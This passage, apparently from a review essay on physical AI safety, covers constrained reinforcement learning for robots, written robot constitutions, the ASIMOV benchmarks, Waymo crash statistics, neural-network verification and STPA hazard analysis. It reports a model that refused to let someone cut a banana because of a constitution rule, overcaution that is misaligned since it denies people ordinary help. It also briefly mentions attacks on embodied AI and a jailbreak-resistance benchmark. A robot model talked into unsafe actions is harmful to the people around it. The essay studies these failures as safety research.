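The cost also doesn't reflect how bad a violation is, since bumping into a door counts the same as knocking a knife off a table. A developer could grade the costs, for example 1 for a bump and 1,000 for a serious burn. But the constraint applies to the average, so a limit of 1 per run would still permit one serious burn in every 1,000 runs if nothing else went wrong. SafeVLA did much better on rare disasters than its formula requires. Its worst test run had about a thirty-fifth of the cost of FLaRe's worst. But the constraint doesn't ensure that this will happen again with another robot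 or task.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that penalties on expected cost often leave some violations in place or make the policy too cautious. Its method instead trains a second network to estimate from camera images which situations are still safe. Training rewards the task while the robot is inside the safe region, and rewards recovery when it gets near the edge. In the tea example, the robot would no longer trade a faster pour against a small chance of a scald. Across five benchmarks, this cut the safety cost by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 0.13 compared with SafeVLA. The boundary of the safe region is still a learned estimate, so it can be wrong.

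It is harder to prevent harm that nobody included in the cost. None of SafeVLA's five kinds of trouble describes contact with a person, so a policy could score perfectly on all five and still scald someone. One of Zhang and colleagues' own tests shows how much the results depend on which kinds of trouble appear in training. When they repeated the training in simple one-room scenes without the five kinds, the cost of finding an object was 5.0 instead of 1.9, and success fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. This is Leveson's missing requirement again, and reinforcement learning does not remove it, because someone still has to think of the hand near the mug and put it into the training. *ShieldVLA* reduces this work by having a vision-language model score scenes for safety against a rubric, but a danger that neither the rubric nor the model covers would still go unpenalised.

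SafeVLA's policy became less safe under distribution shift. When Zhang and colleagues changed the colours in the simulated homes, the safety cost rose from 0.4 to 1.8 for picking up an object, and from 8.1 or 9.0 (the paper gives both figures) to about 15 for finding and picking one up. They call the effect of such changes limited, and the policy did remain safer than FLaRe's had been in familiar conditions. But colour is a mild change, and a real home also has pets, wet floors and people who move things while the robot is working.

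Making a policy safer can also reduce its task success. A version of FLaRe with a fixed penalty for violations lowered the violation score for finding an object from 12.4 to 4.8, but its success rate fell from 82% to 75%, and on the hardest task from 61% to 45%. SafeVLA avoided this trade-off by adjusting the multiplier during training, although Zhang and colleagues found that a much stricter limit might slightly lower success. A company whose customers complain about slow robots would have a reason to relax the limit.

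Even a well-chosen limit applies only during training. *VLSA* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning usually treats safety as a soft objective, so nothing enforces a boundary when the robot is running. It therefore proposes a constraint layer outside the policy.

### Written rules for robots

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that a developer puts into a model's prompt. Roboticists used to dismiss Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics because nobody could program a sentence of English into a machine. Language models have removed that obstacle, but somebody still has to choose the rules.

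Sermanet and colleagues had a model write rules for the dangerous scenes they had generated. One rule reads "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". The model then merged the rules, dropping repeats and those that conflicted with others. To improve a rule, a language model repeatedly invents a situation in which the rule gives a bad result and amends the rule to handle it. The amended rules tend to become general and wordy.

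Researchers tested constitutions on ASIMOV, a benchmark that measures how often a model agrees with people about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 83.6% of the time without a constitution and 87.7% with the one that did best overall, so most of the relevant common sense was already in the model. The constitution made a much larger difference when the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, raising agreement from 33.6% to 80.9%. The comparison slightly favors the constitution, because the model without one had to answer a vaguer question. The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the two results with the constitution.

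That constitution is about 298,000 characters long, so it is slow for a model to process and very hard for a person to check. A shorter one, with 32 rules and about 12,500 characters, averaged 82.3% and seems a better choice for a robot that has to act quickly.

Rules also go wrong in ways their writers did not expect. In a live video test, a model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution included a rule against cutting fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that no perfect constitution exists, and that a model needs common sense to interpret one. The main benefit of a constitution may be that a family or a hospital can read and change it, which they cannot do with a network's parameters.

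A constitution doesn't stop people from trying to talk a model out of its rules. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews over 500 papers on attacks and defences, and describes attacks on every stage from the sensors to the robot's plans. Sermanet and colleagues therefore propose, but did not build, a physically separate "safety brain" that would hold the constitution and check the main model's instructions to the body.

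### From questions about danger to real robots

A newer version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, tests whether models can spot danger in video and respect the limits of a particular robot's body. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) used it to test the leading general models of September 2025. The benchmark has 319 written scenarios based on hospital injury reports, 287 generated videos, and 164 images paired with a physical limit such as the heaviest load the robot can lift.

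On average, the best models identified the likely injury in 92.3% of written scenarios. On video, accuracy fell by 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.1. For some videos, the models also had to name the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of people's answers in 56% of these videos, but even a half-second error can matter when a robot is pouring something.

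The models did worst on the limits of the robot's body, which they violated in 38.6% to 75% of cases. In one example, the instructions described a simple clamp that could not hold anything likely to rotate out of it, and asked for a safe place to grip an object. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave unsafe answers. A model that correctly identifies a hot pan as dangerous can therefore still choose a grip that drops it. Longer reasoning and extra training on examples that worked through the physical limits before answering both helped. Models trained on those examples did better than every leading model in the test.

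The models in these tests only answered questions about text, images and generated video, without moving a robot, and they are now more than a year old. Google DeepMind has since released several robot models. In April 2026 Google called Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 its safest robotics model to date, and in July it said the same of the successor, ER 2. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, ER 2 is better at noticing when a person is close, and halts until the area is clear. ASIMOV-Agentic, a new test released with ER 2, examines whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe commands from the model that controls movement, and whether it asks a human for help. This is closer to a robot's actual work than answering questions about injuries. *ARC* (2026) objects that passing the test is still no evidence of what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

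The latest version is Gemini Robotics 2.5, released on 10 November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model and says it improves safety. Google released it with ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which tests how well a robot's model resists people who try to talk it into misbehaving. Google reported 99.5% resistance for its general model Gemini 4 Argon (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance*, 2026). If that figure counts individual attempts, one in 200 succeeded, which is a good result for a single home but less reassuring for a fleet that strangers can talk to all day.

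The same announcement reported a pilot at Mercedes-Benz in which real robots picked and packed parts with a 96% success rate. That is higher than the success rates Häon and Stocking found in published research, but it measures only how often the robots finished the task. A failure could be a part left in the bin or a part dropped on someone's foot, and both lower the rate equally.

### Steering from inside the model

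Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal numbers represent. Once they find a pattern that corresponds to a concept, they can strengthen or weaken it while the model runs, which is called steering. For example, if they found a pattern for slow movement in the tea robot, they could strengthen it whenever a child was in the kitchen, without retraining the policy. They could also monitor a pattern that represents hands and raise an alarm if it stayed weak while a hand was in view.

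Häon and Stocking say that in 2025 they published the first paper to steer robot foundation models this way, and that later studies have also observed and controlled features inside such models. They caution that some newer designs generate movement in a separate module, where many existing techniques may not work. They add that the open collections of robot data are small and narrow, which makes reliable patterns harder to find.

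A more basic weakness of steering as a safety measure is that it does not limit the arm's speed, although strengthening a pattern for slowness should make slow movement more likely. Steering also requires the policy to have learned the relevant concept. For now, it seems more useful for finding out why a policy misbehaved than for preventing an injury.

### The bet on scale and data

Many developers expect these gaps to close as models and datasets grow. Investors are betting billions that robots in use will collect data that makes robots better, and that better robots will sell and collect still more. *The case for physical AI safety* compares this with how internet text transformed language models, and says the bet may be correct. Some of the safety evidence supports this optimism. In ASIMOV-2.0, larger models generally did better than small ones, and every model improved when it had more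 time to reason. The optimists are probably right about dangers that are easy to see and that people often write about, like toys on stoves.

Dangers that depend on purpose are harder to address. The forum essay uses the example of CPR, which can break ribs even when done correctly, although the same force in another setting would be an assault. It argues that better perception cannot settle such cases, because the facts that matter are not in the scene. That seems too strong, since a model can often infer purpose from seeing someone unconscious on the floor, and a person can tell the robot what is going on. The argument is more convincing when two people in the room tell the robot different things.

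Speed is another difficulty. The models that judge danger best are large and slow, while many robots have to work without a network connection, on an onboard computer. The Robot Report writes that Google's on-device robot model can adapt to a new two-armed body, typically with fewer than 200 examples. That is impressive for learning tasks, but 200 examples will not show many of the ways a new gripper can drop a kettle, and the models in ASIMOV-2.0 did worst on the limits of the robot's own body.

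The data that robots collect in use will also contain few of the events that matter most. A tea robot might scald someone only once in ten million pours, and each new example for its maker to train on would be an injury. Near misses are more common and contain much of the same information. The maker could train on every pour in which a hand came close, if the robot's sensors detected the hand and the company kept the recordings.

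## What tests, road records and proofs can show

A tea robot that scalds someone once in ten million pours has only a 0.1% chance of scalding anyone in a test of 10,000 pours, so it will almost certainly pass. Developers of self-driving cars face the same problem on a larger scale, and researchers in that field have worked out how much can be concluded from a clean record.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

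Suppose a fleet of cars causes r deaths per mile on average. Its chance of driving n miles without a death is

e^(−r × n)

This chance is about 5% when r × n equals 3. A fleet with a rate above 3/n would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record, so after n miles without a death we can say with 95% confidence that

r < 3/n

Showing fewer than one death per 100 million miles therefore takes about 300 million miles without a death. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that American roads had 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, so even showing that a vehicle matches that rate takes 250 million such miles. Driverless Future calculates that only 67 million miles would be needed for 50% confidence, which is a low standard for a machine that can kill.

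Each death during the test increases the number of miles needed. After n miles, the upper limit on the death rate is 3/n with no deaths, about 4.7/n with one and 6.3/n with two. A fleet with two deaths would therefore need about 630 million miles, instead of 300 million, to show a rate below one death per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, that no company could drive far enough to prove its cars safe before releasing them.

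Minor collisions are much more common than serious ones, so it takes fewer miles to measure their rate. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) concludes that 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate or large differences in the rate of the least severe collisions. But a low rate of minor collisions doesn't necessarily mean a low rate of fatal ones.

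### Waymo's record

Robotaxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, have the largest public record of any robots in this dispute. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, covers 56.7 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat and sorts crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction relative to the human benchmarks was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), and the rate of injury crashes involving a single vehicle was also significantly lower.

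Waymo's own data cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company compares them with a human benchmark, counting every crash regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
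| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |

The 95% reduction in the first row amounts to 55 fewer crashes than the benchmark predicts, which implies that about 58 were expected and about three happened. Allowing for chance, a count of three is consistent with a true average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is between 85% and 99% if the benchmark is right. A critic would therefore have more reason to question the benchmark than the small count.

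Injury crashes were 93% below the benchmark for pedestrians and 86% below for cyclists. Rear-end collisions were only 48% below, and they make up about half of the remaining injury crashes.

### How the human benchmark works

Waymo's researchers calculate a human benchmark by dividing the number of vehicles in police-recorded crashes by the miles people drove in the counties where Waymo operates. They count vehicles rather than crashes because a crash between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the benchmark, while a crash between a Waymo and a human driver adds only one to Waymo's count. Comparing Waymo's crashed cars with the number of human crashes would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad as it is. They leave out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars.

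They then make two adjustments. Some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, so they give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Scanlon and colleagues report that after the commercial launch in San Francisco, this raised the expected human crash rate more than 30% above the county average. The second adjustment, which applies only to the "any reported injury" row, accounts for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without it, the benchmark in that row would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction about 74% instead of 82%.

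*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an outside study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used a different method and also found a large reduction in crashes. The institute took the crash reports that self-driving companies must file with the federal road safety regulator, removed the duplicates, and judged from the remaining accounts whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each incident. Of the 736 crashes, 22% qualified, including 64 in which a Waymo had no human driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo supplied the mileage, but the institute decided which crashes to count.

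IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo's own figure for injury crashes is 90%. The two San Francisco figures measure different outcomes, so both can be true. But Teoh and colleagues also compared Waymo's San Francisco cars with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars spend their time. This difference in comparison groups probably explains part of the gap.

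### Criticisms of the comparison

Henry Liu, who directs a self-driving research centre at the University of Michigan, objected in Zipper's *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026) that Waymo had driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less. The benchmark leaves out freeways, which answers part of this objection, but it still includes some fast roads. Waymo also says that its present cities have little snow and that it cannot yet adjust for the time of day.

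Many of the cars are empty, which reduces injuries without any improvement in driving. Koopman points out that a taxi always carries a driver and has a passenger about half the time, while a robotaxi has one passenger half the time and is otherwise empty. The taxi averages 1.5 people and the robotaxi 0.5, so he would expect only a third as much harm to occupants. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty. But empty seats don't protect pedestrians or stop airbags from deploying, and the reductions for pedestrians and airbag deployments are about as large as the others, so empty seats can explain only a small part of the record.

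The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a robotaxi could beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Waymo cites research with the insurer Swiss Re that also used a stricter benchmark, drivers of recent cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers, compared with 92% fewer than drivers in general. The stricter benchmark changed the result little, but it can also include drunk and distracted drivers.

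A New York report compared Waymo with the city's for-hire drivers. It found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes overall but a significantly higher rate of crashes with serious injury or death, according to Miller (2026), who considers the finding wrong. Professional drivers are a sensible comparison for a taxi service, but Waymo has had so few serious crashes that including or excluding one or two can change the rate a great deal.

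The road record provides its weakest evidence on deaths. By the time Waymo had driven about 127 million miles, its cars had been in two fatal crashes, though the company was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, divided the miles by the deaths and got a worse rate than the average for American drivers, which is about one death per 80 million miles. But at that average rate, 1.6 deaths would be expected over the distance Waymo had driven, and two or more would occur about 47% of the time. Two deaths are therefore not evidence that Waymo is either worse or better than average. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to judge deaths separately, and Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles.

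Crash data also leave out some harm. The comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police data on human drivers exclude them too. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a freeway crash in which an SUV tried to drive around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. A similar crash on a city street would not appear in the comparison if nothing touched the Waymo. The comparison also leaves out the robotaxis that blocked San Francisco junctions during a power cut in December 2025 and those that drove past stopped school buses without hitting a child.

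### When the software changes

The 3/n formula assumes that the same driver drove all n miles. When Waymo installs new software, it replaces the driver that drove the earlier miles. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates, because bad software could make a safe fleet dangerous overnight. Waymo answers that each major update goes through testing and review, and that safety researchers routinely pool different versions of a technology, as they have with automatic emergency braking.

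If every software change reset the mileage count, the proof would be almost impossible. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026, judging by the difference between its latest total and the 220 million miles that Waymo (2026) reported through March. At that pace, it would have to keep its software unchanged for a year and a half to collect 300 million miles.

Some evidence still applies after an update. The update may leave the brakes and sensors unchanged, and the company can replay old recordings of difficult moments to see what the new software would do. Earlier updates are evidence too. If a company has released 40 updates and none made its cars much more dangerous, the 3/n rule puts the chance that the next one will do so below about 7.5%, provided it is the same kind of change. This argument would not cover an update that replaces the whole policy, because that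 is a different kind of change.

Waymo's injury record looks consistent with updates that did no harm. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites an earlier study that found 80% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles, close to the 82% in the current data. But Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, acknowledge that an all-time average can hide a recent decline in safety. They suggest also reporting results for a rolling window of recent miles, or for each version once it has driven far enough.

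Three months of data would clearly show if an update had made Waymo's cars as dangerous as human drivers. Over the 50 million miles driven in that time, human drivers at the benchmark rate would have about ten crashes with serious injury or death, while Waymo at its usual rate would have one or none. But a change in the death rate alone could go unnoticed for years, because at the national rate those miles would produce only 0.6 deaths.

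### Who gets the credit

The record makes it very likely that Waymo's service injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do on similar city streets. Better policies may not be the only reason, because the cars also have detailed maps, several kinds of sensor and a maintenance crew, and Waymo decides where and in what weather they drive. The cars also have remote assistance, in which staff at a distance answer queries from the software or guide a car when the software is uncertain. Waymo says this help is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, argues that no company should call its car safe without describing the "human babysitting" behind it.

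None of these studies separates the policy's contribution from that of the rest of the system. A researcher would need to keep the policy fixed while something else changed, for example by comparing crash rates before and after a cut in remote staff. The federal crash data wouldn't be enough, because they don't distinguish a remote worker who steers the car from one who answers a question, and companies don't have to report their mileage.

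Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo vehicles rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. A more capable policy might brake more gently or leave itself more room, but it can't make the driver behind pay attention. These results give some support to both sides. They fit the system view that other people will matter more as policies improve, but they also show how much harm good driving can prevent, since human drivers cause most of the collisions that Waymo avoids.

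### Proofs about neural networks

A proof could avoid the need for hundreds of millions of miles of driving, because it covers every input in a range at once. To formally verify a neural network, engineers specify a range of inputs and a property that the output should have. The verifier then proves that the property holds for every input in the range, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

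Imagine a one-unit network that controls the tea robot's spout. Its input d is the distance in metres from the mug to the nearest hand, and its output is

flow = max(0, 2d − 0.8)

The property to prove is that no water flows when a hand is within 0.3 metres. Since 2d − 0.8 increases with d, its highest value in that region is −0.2, at 0.3 metres. The flow is therefore zero at every distance from 0 to 0.3 metres, including distances nobody tests. If the developer extends the region to 0.5 metres, the proof fails because a hand at that distance gives a flow of 0.2.

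Larger networks combine many units like this one, each of which can be on or off. A network with 300 units has up to 2^300 combinations, too many to check one by one. Verifiers instead calculate limits on the output across a whole region of inputs. If those limits are too loose to settle the question, they split the region into smaller pieces.

The standard test case is a set of experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. Each network has 300 hidden units. It receives five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and chooses one of five pieces of advice. Researchers have proved that most of these networks never report the way as clear when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. By 2025, verifiers were also working on image classifiers as large as VGG16, which has about 138 million parameters, but they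 usually checked only that slight changes to one particular photograph would not change its label. Many vision-language-action models are larger still, with billions of parameters.

Size may turn out to be an easier problem than specifying what to prove, since verifiers and computers keep improving. In the spout example, somebody has already measured the distance to the hand. A policy that works from camera images receives about 150,000 numbers for even a small colour picture, and no formula picks out the pictures in which a hand is near the mug. The hand may be a child's, gloved or half hidden behind the kettle. A developer could train a second network to recognise such pictures, but then the proof would hold only for the hands that this network recognises. Leveson's point that a proof compares one formal model with another applies here.

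A proof that allows for small changes to a photograph's pixels does not cover a hand moving by five centimetres, because that movement changes many pixels completely. Some researchers replace the camera with a network that generates a picture from a few numbers, such as an aircraft's position on a taxiway, and prove properties of that network combined with the one that processes the picture. "Stay on the taxiway" then has an exact meaning, but only for pictures the first network can generate. Proving "never hit a person" would also require a model of how the robot and the person will move over time.

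Proofs are more practical for the lower layers of a robot, whose inputs are joint angles and speeds. A developer could set an exact speed limit for the joints and try to prove that a network like Figure's low-level controller never commands a higher speed. But a line of conventional code that caps the network's output would also enforce a limit this simple.

### Robots without a road record

Home and factory robots have a far shorter operating record than Waymo's cars. If Figure's robot had hurt nobody in any of the 30 homes where the company tested it, the 3/n rule would show only that it hurts someone in fewer than about one home in ten. Even if 1,000 robots each worked four hours a day for a year, or 1.46 million hours in total, without seriously injuring anyone, the true rate could still be as high as two serious injuries per million hours. At that rate, a family that used such a robot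 four hours a day for ten years would have about a 3% chance of a serious injury.

Household tasks also lack a human benchmark. Governments measure how far people drive, but nobody counts how often they pour tea, so hospital records of scalds can't be turned into a rate per pour. Factories have better data because employers record both injuries and hours worked, but the injury rate for moving boxes inside a fence is poor evidence about the risk of handing tools to a colleague.

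Developers try to make up the difference with simulation, which can produce ten million pours without endangering anybody. The 3/n rule applies to these pours as well, but it limits only the rate of scalds in the simulator. The rate in a real kitchen could be higher by as much as the simulator is wrong:

real rate ≤ simulated rate + error of the simulator

If ten million simulated pours produce no scalds, the scald rate in simulation is below 3 in 10 million. But if the simulator gets a splash or a sudden reach wrong in one real pour in 1,000, the real scald rate could differ from the simulated one by as much as 1 in 1,000, and another billion simulated pours would not reduce that difference. Only pours on real hardware can show how large it is.

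How well simulated results carry over to a real robot depends on what the simulator has to imitate. Figure trained its low-level controller in simulated environments and then used it on a real humanoid, so simulated balance and walking can transfer well. Splashing water, soft objects and people's reactions are harder to imitate. The SafeVLA tests in recoloured homes showed that appearance matters too. Without violation rates from a real robot, nobody can tell how much of SafeVLA's improvement would carry over to hardware.

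Waymo is a rare case in which simulated results can be compared with real ones. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the human drivers with the company's software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Teoh and colleagues found the same pattern on real roads, with a much larger reduction in collisions where the Waymo vehicle would have hit someone else. The simulation correctly indicated where the benefit would be greatest. It is less useful for predicting the size of the benefit, because the fatal Chandler crashes can't be compared directly with the mostly minor ones in the road data.

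## How hazard analysis finds dangers before an accident

Hazard analysis is a structured way to identify dangers before a robot starts work. A simulator can replay a fatal crash that has already happened, but if a danger has not hurt anyone yet, somebody has to think of it before developers can simulate it, train against it or guard against it. If Leveson is right that most software accidents come from missing or unsafe requirements, hazard analysis is also the engineers' best chance of finding those requirements before an accident.

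### Going through the parts

The older approach, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), starts with a list of parts. For each part, engineers write down its job, the ways it can fail, the likely causes and the effects. They score each failure for severity, likelihood and how well existing checks would catch it, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) used scores from 1 to 5, so the product ranges from 1 to 125. The product is only a rough guide, because a rare failure that could kill someone (5 × 1 × 4) can score the same as a frequent nuisance (2 × 5 × 2).

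FMEA suits parts that wear out or break. For example, it would lead an engineer to ask what happens to a raised robot arm when its brake fails. It is much weaker at finding accidents in which every part works. Suppose a worker reaches across a workbench while a robot arm is clearing tools from it, and the policy misclassifies the worker's forearm as an object to grasp. The camera sends a sharp image, the motors follow the policy's commands exactly, and the gripper closes with its normal force, crushing the worker's wrist. The engineer's table lists failures such as a blurred camera, a slipping motor and a gripper that won't open, but it misses this accident because every part met its specification.

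An engineer could add a row for the policy, with "picks up the wrong object" as the failure. Sulaman et al. note that versions of FMEA for software include incorrect behaviour. But the engineer would probably record the effect as the wrong object in the tray rather than an injury, because the colleague is not a part of the robot and has no row. FMEA also considers one cause at a time, while this injury requires a mistake by the policy, a forearm on the bench and a grip strong enough to hurt.

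Fault tree analysis, which dates from work on the Minuteman missile in the early 1960s, handles combinations better. The engineer starts with an accident, such as the gripper closing on a person, and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. A tree for the forearm injury would show that a weaker gripper prevents it even when the policy is wrong. However, the method only covers accidents that someone has already thought of.

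### STPA on a warehouse vehicle

STPA also starts with the harm to prevent, but then examines every command that could lead to it, whether or not anything breaks. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) applies it to a warehouse vehicle. Negri heads the robotics safety centre at Amazon Robotics and presented the analysis at MIT's STAMP workshop in March 2026.

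The vehicle carries goods between storage and picking stations at up to 2 metres per second, day and night, on floors that people also use. A neural network combines readings from a laser scanner and a depth camera into a picture of the surroundings. Separate software plans the path and controls the motors, so the vehicle uses learned perception but not a complete learned policy.

An analyst first lists the losses to prevent. Negri lists three: an injured or killed worker, damage to the building or equipment, and downtime. The analyst then lists the hazards that could lead to these losses. The vehicle could touch a person or come very close, move fast near a person, be in a restricted zone, or be unable to move. Finally, the analyst turns each hazard into a constraint. For example, the vehicle must always be further from any person than its braking distance. It may go no faster than 1 metre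 per second within two metres of a person, and no faster than 0.5 metres per second within one metre.

The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands, who or what receives them, and what information comes back. Here a human operator sets the missions, the vehicle's software plans and steers, and the motors and sensors do the physical work. Negri assumed a starting design that lacked five functions. It could not:

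- recognise unfamiliar inputs
- notice a gradual decline in the AI's accuracy
- slow down in proportion to the risk
- show the operator how well the AI was working at that moment
- make sure that safety commands arrived.

Some of these gaps are easy to see in the diagram. The only information the operator receives is a periodic log, and the vehicle's built-in safety logic allows only normal driving or an emergency stop.

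For each command, the analyst asks about four ways in which it could be unsafe. Negri found nine unsafe control actions, including these:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example from the warehouse vehicle |
| --- | --- |
| Not given | No stop command, although a person is within braking distance |
| Given when harmful | After an unfamiliar input, perception passes on a confident but wrong picture of the scene |
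| Wrong time or order | The vehicle starts moving again while a person is still 0.8 metres away |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The vehicle stays stopped because it has misidentified an object |

The four kinds are prompts more than strict categories. For example, one of the nine is a vehicle that slows only to 1.5 metres per second near a person when the limit is 1.0. Negri puts it under wrong timing, although the problem is that the vehicle slows too little.

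In *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements*, Leveson asks the same four questions about a chemical reactor like the English one that overheated. By answering them, she arrives at the rule that the English reactor's programmers lacked, which is that water must come before catalyst. The example explains the method well, but because Leveson already knew about the accident, it is weak evidence that an analyst would have found the rule beforehand.

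The analyst next asks why each unsafe command might occur. Negri describes nine scenarios, and in six of them nothing has broken. In one, workers wear yellow vests that don't match the network's training data. In another, the colour of the lighting changes and the network's accuracy drops from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months. It then makes more than four times as many errors, and nobody gets a warning. In a third, 50 vehicles share a system meant for 20, and the delay before a vehicle reacts grows from 22 to 180 milliseconds. At full speed, a vehicle travels 36 centimetres in that time instead of 4.

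The three scenarios with a fault are a deteriorating laser scanner, a drifting motion sensor and radio interference that blocks an emergency stop command. An engineer using FMEA would probably find all three.

The last step is to write requirements that prevent the unsafe commands. Negri's analysis produced eight.

| Requirement | What has to meet it |
| --- | --- |
| Detect hazards in at least 98% of 50,000 test scenarios | Learned perception |
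| Still detect people in at least 99% of scenarios where one sensor has failed | Perception, with the remaining sensors |
| Keep the error in the vehicle's estimated position below 0.2 metres | Perception |
| Send a stop command within 100 milliseconds of detecting a person within braking distance, and never later than 150 | Motion controller |
| Slow to 0.5 metres per second within two seconds if inputs are unfamiliar or performance declines | Speed limit |
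| Make at least 95% of safety interventions work, and create new hazards in fewer than 2% | Motion controller |
| Confirm safety commands within 10 milliseconds, and resend them up to three times | Network link |
| Give the operator live safety figures, and investigate any decline of more than 5% within 24 hours | Display and staffing |

Three of the eight requirements apply to perception and five to the rest of the system. This split is weaker evidence for the system safety view than it seems, because an analyst who starts with a diagram of the whole system will naturally write requirements for all of it. The requirements do show how much there is to do besides improving the model. A better model would help with the yellow vests, but not with a stop command blocked by radio interference.

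The eight requirements also have weaknesses. The 100-millisecond limit for a stop command starts when the vehicle detects a person, so a vehicle could meet it and still hit someone it never detected. The detection target is stricter with a failed sensor (99%) than with all sensors working (98%). None of the requirements limits how many vehicles may share a zone. Negri assumes a maximum of 40, but that is twice the number the system could handle in the overcrowding scenario.

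It's too early to tell whether these requirements make the vehicle safer. Negri presented the design as a proposal and planned to test it in more than 10,000 simulated scenarios, then on 10 vehicles for 30 days and on 120 for six months.

### Analysing a policy that has no separate parts

In Negri's vehicle, perception, planning and braking are separate components with commands passing between them. A policy that goes straight from sensor readings to motor commands has no such components to analyse. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the task into phases. They train the policy on the whole task, test it separately in each phase under disturbances such as wind or sensor noise, and look for unsafe actions of the four kinds. They use the results to limit where the robot may operate or to change its training.

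One test of this approach used a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. The reported results cover the phase in which it flies around trees. The drone got past a single tree in all 20 runs in calm air. Its success rate fell to 95% in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the rate was 90%. Even in the calm runs past one tree, the drone sometimes came closer than the required 0.25 metres, which could not be seen from the success rate alone.

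Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe to use in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles like those in its training. That conclusion is generous, because if 95% means 19 successes in 20 runs, the true failure rate could be more than one in five, and the drone was already breaking its separation rule in calm air. They also added flights in stronger wind to the training and a penalty for coming too close to obstacles, but did not report the results. The tests therefore support using the method to find weaknesses, but not yet to repair them.

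In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) extended STPA to cover how the model is developed. In the warehouse, this could lead an analyst to whoever chose training images without yellow vests. Their version found more hazards, causes and remedies than ordinary STPA, but it was more complex and took longer. Developers are also adapting the older method, FMEA. Torc, which develops driverless trucks, describes a version for machine learning in *Introducing The ML FMEA*.

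### Robots that take any instruction

Negri could list the vehicle's jobs because it has only a few, but nobody can list every job for a home robot that accepts any request. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that experts working by hand cannot keep up with so many combinations of tasks and surroundings, and proposes automating part of the work.

ARGOS starts with an instruction such as "Deliver hot soup while a child is playing" and splits it into its elements. It then looks up each element's physical properties in a set of rules written by experts. For example, children move suddenly and unpredictably, and a delivery has to stay stable. A language model works out how up to three of these factors could combine to hurt someone. In this example, it found that an emergency stop to avoid the child could spill the soup and scald them. The model then combines this danger with safety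 standards and the robot's technical limits to write a requirement, in this case that the robot brake gently when carrying something hot.

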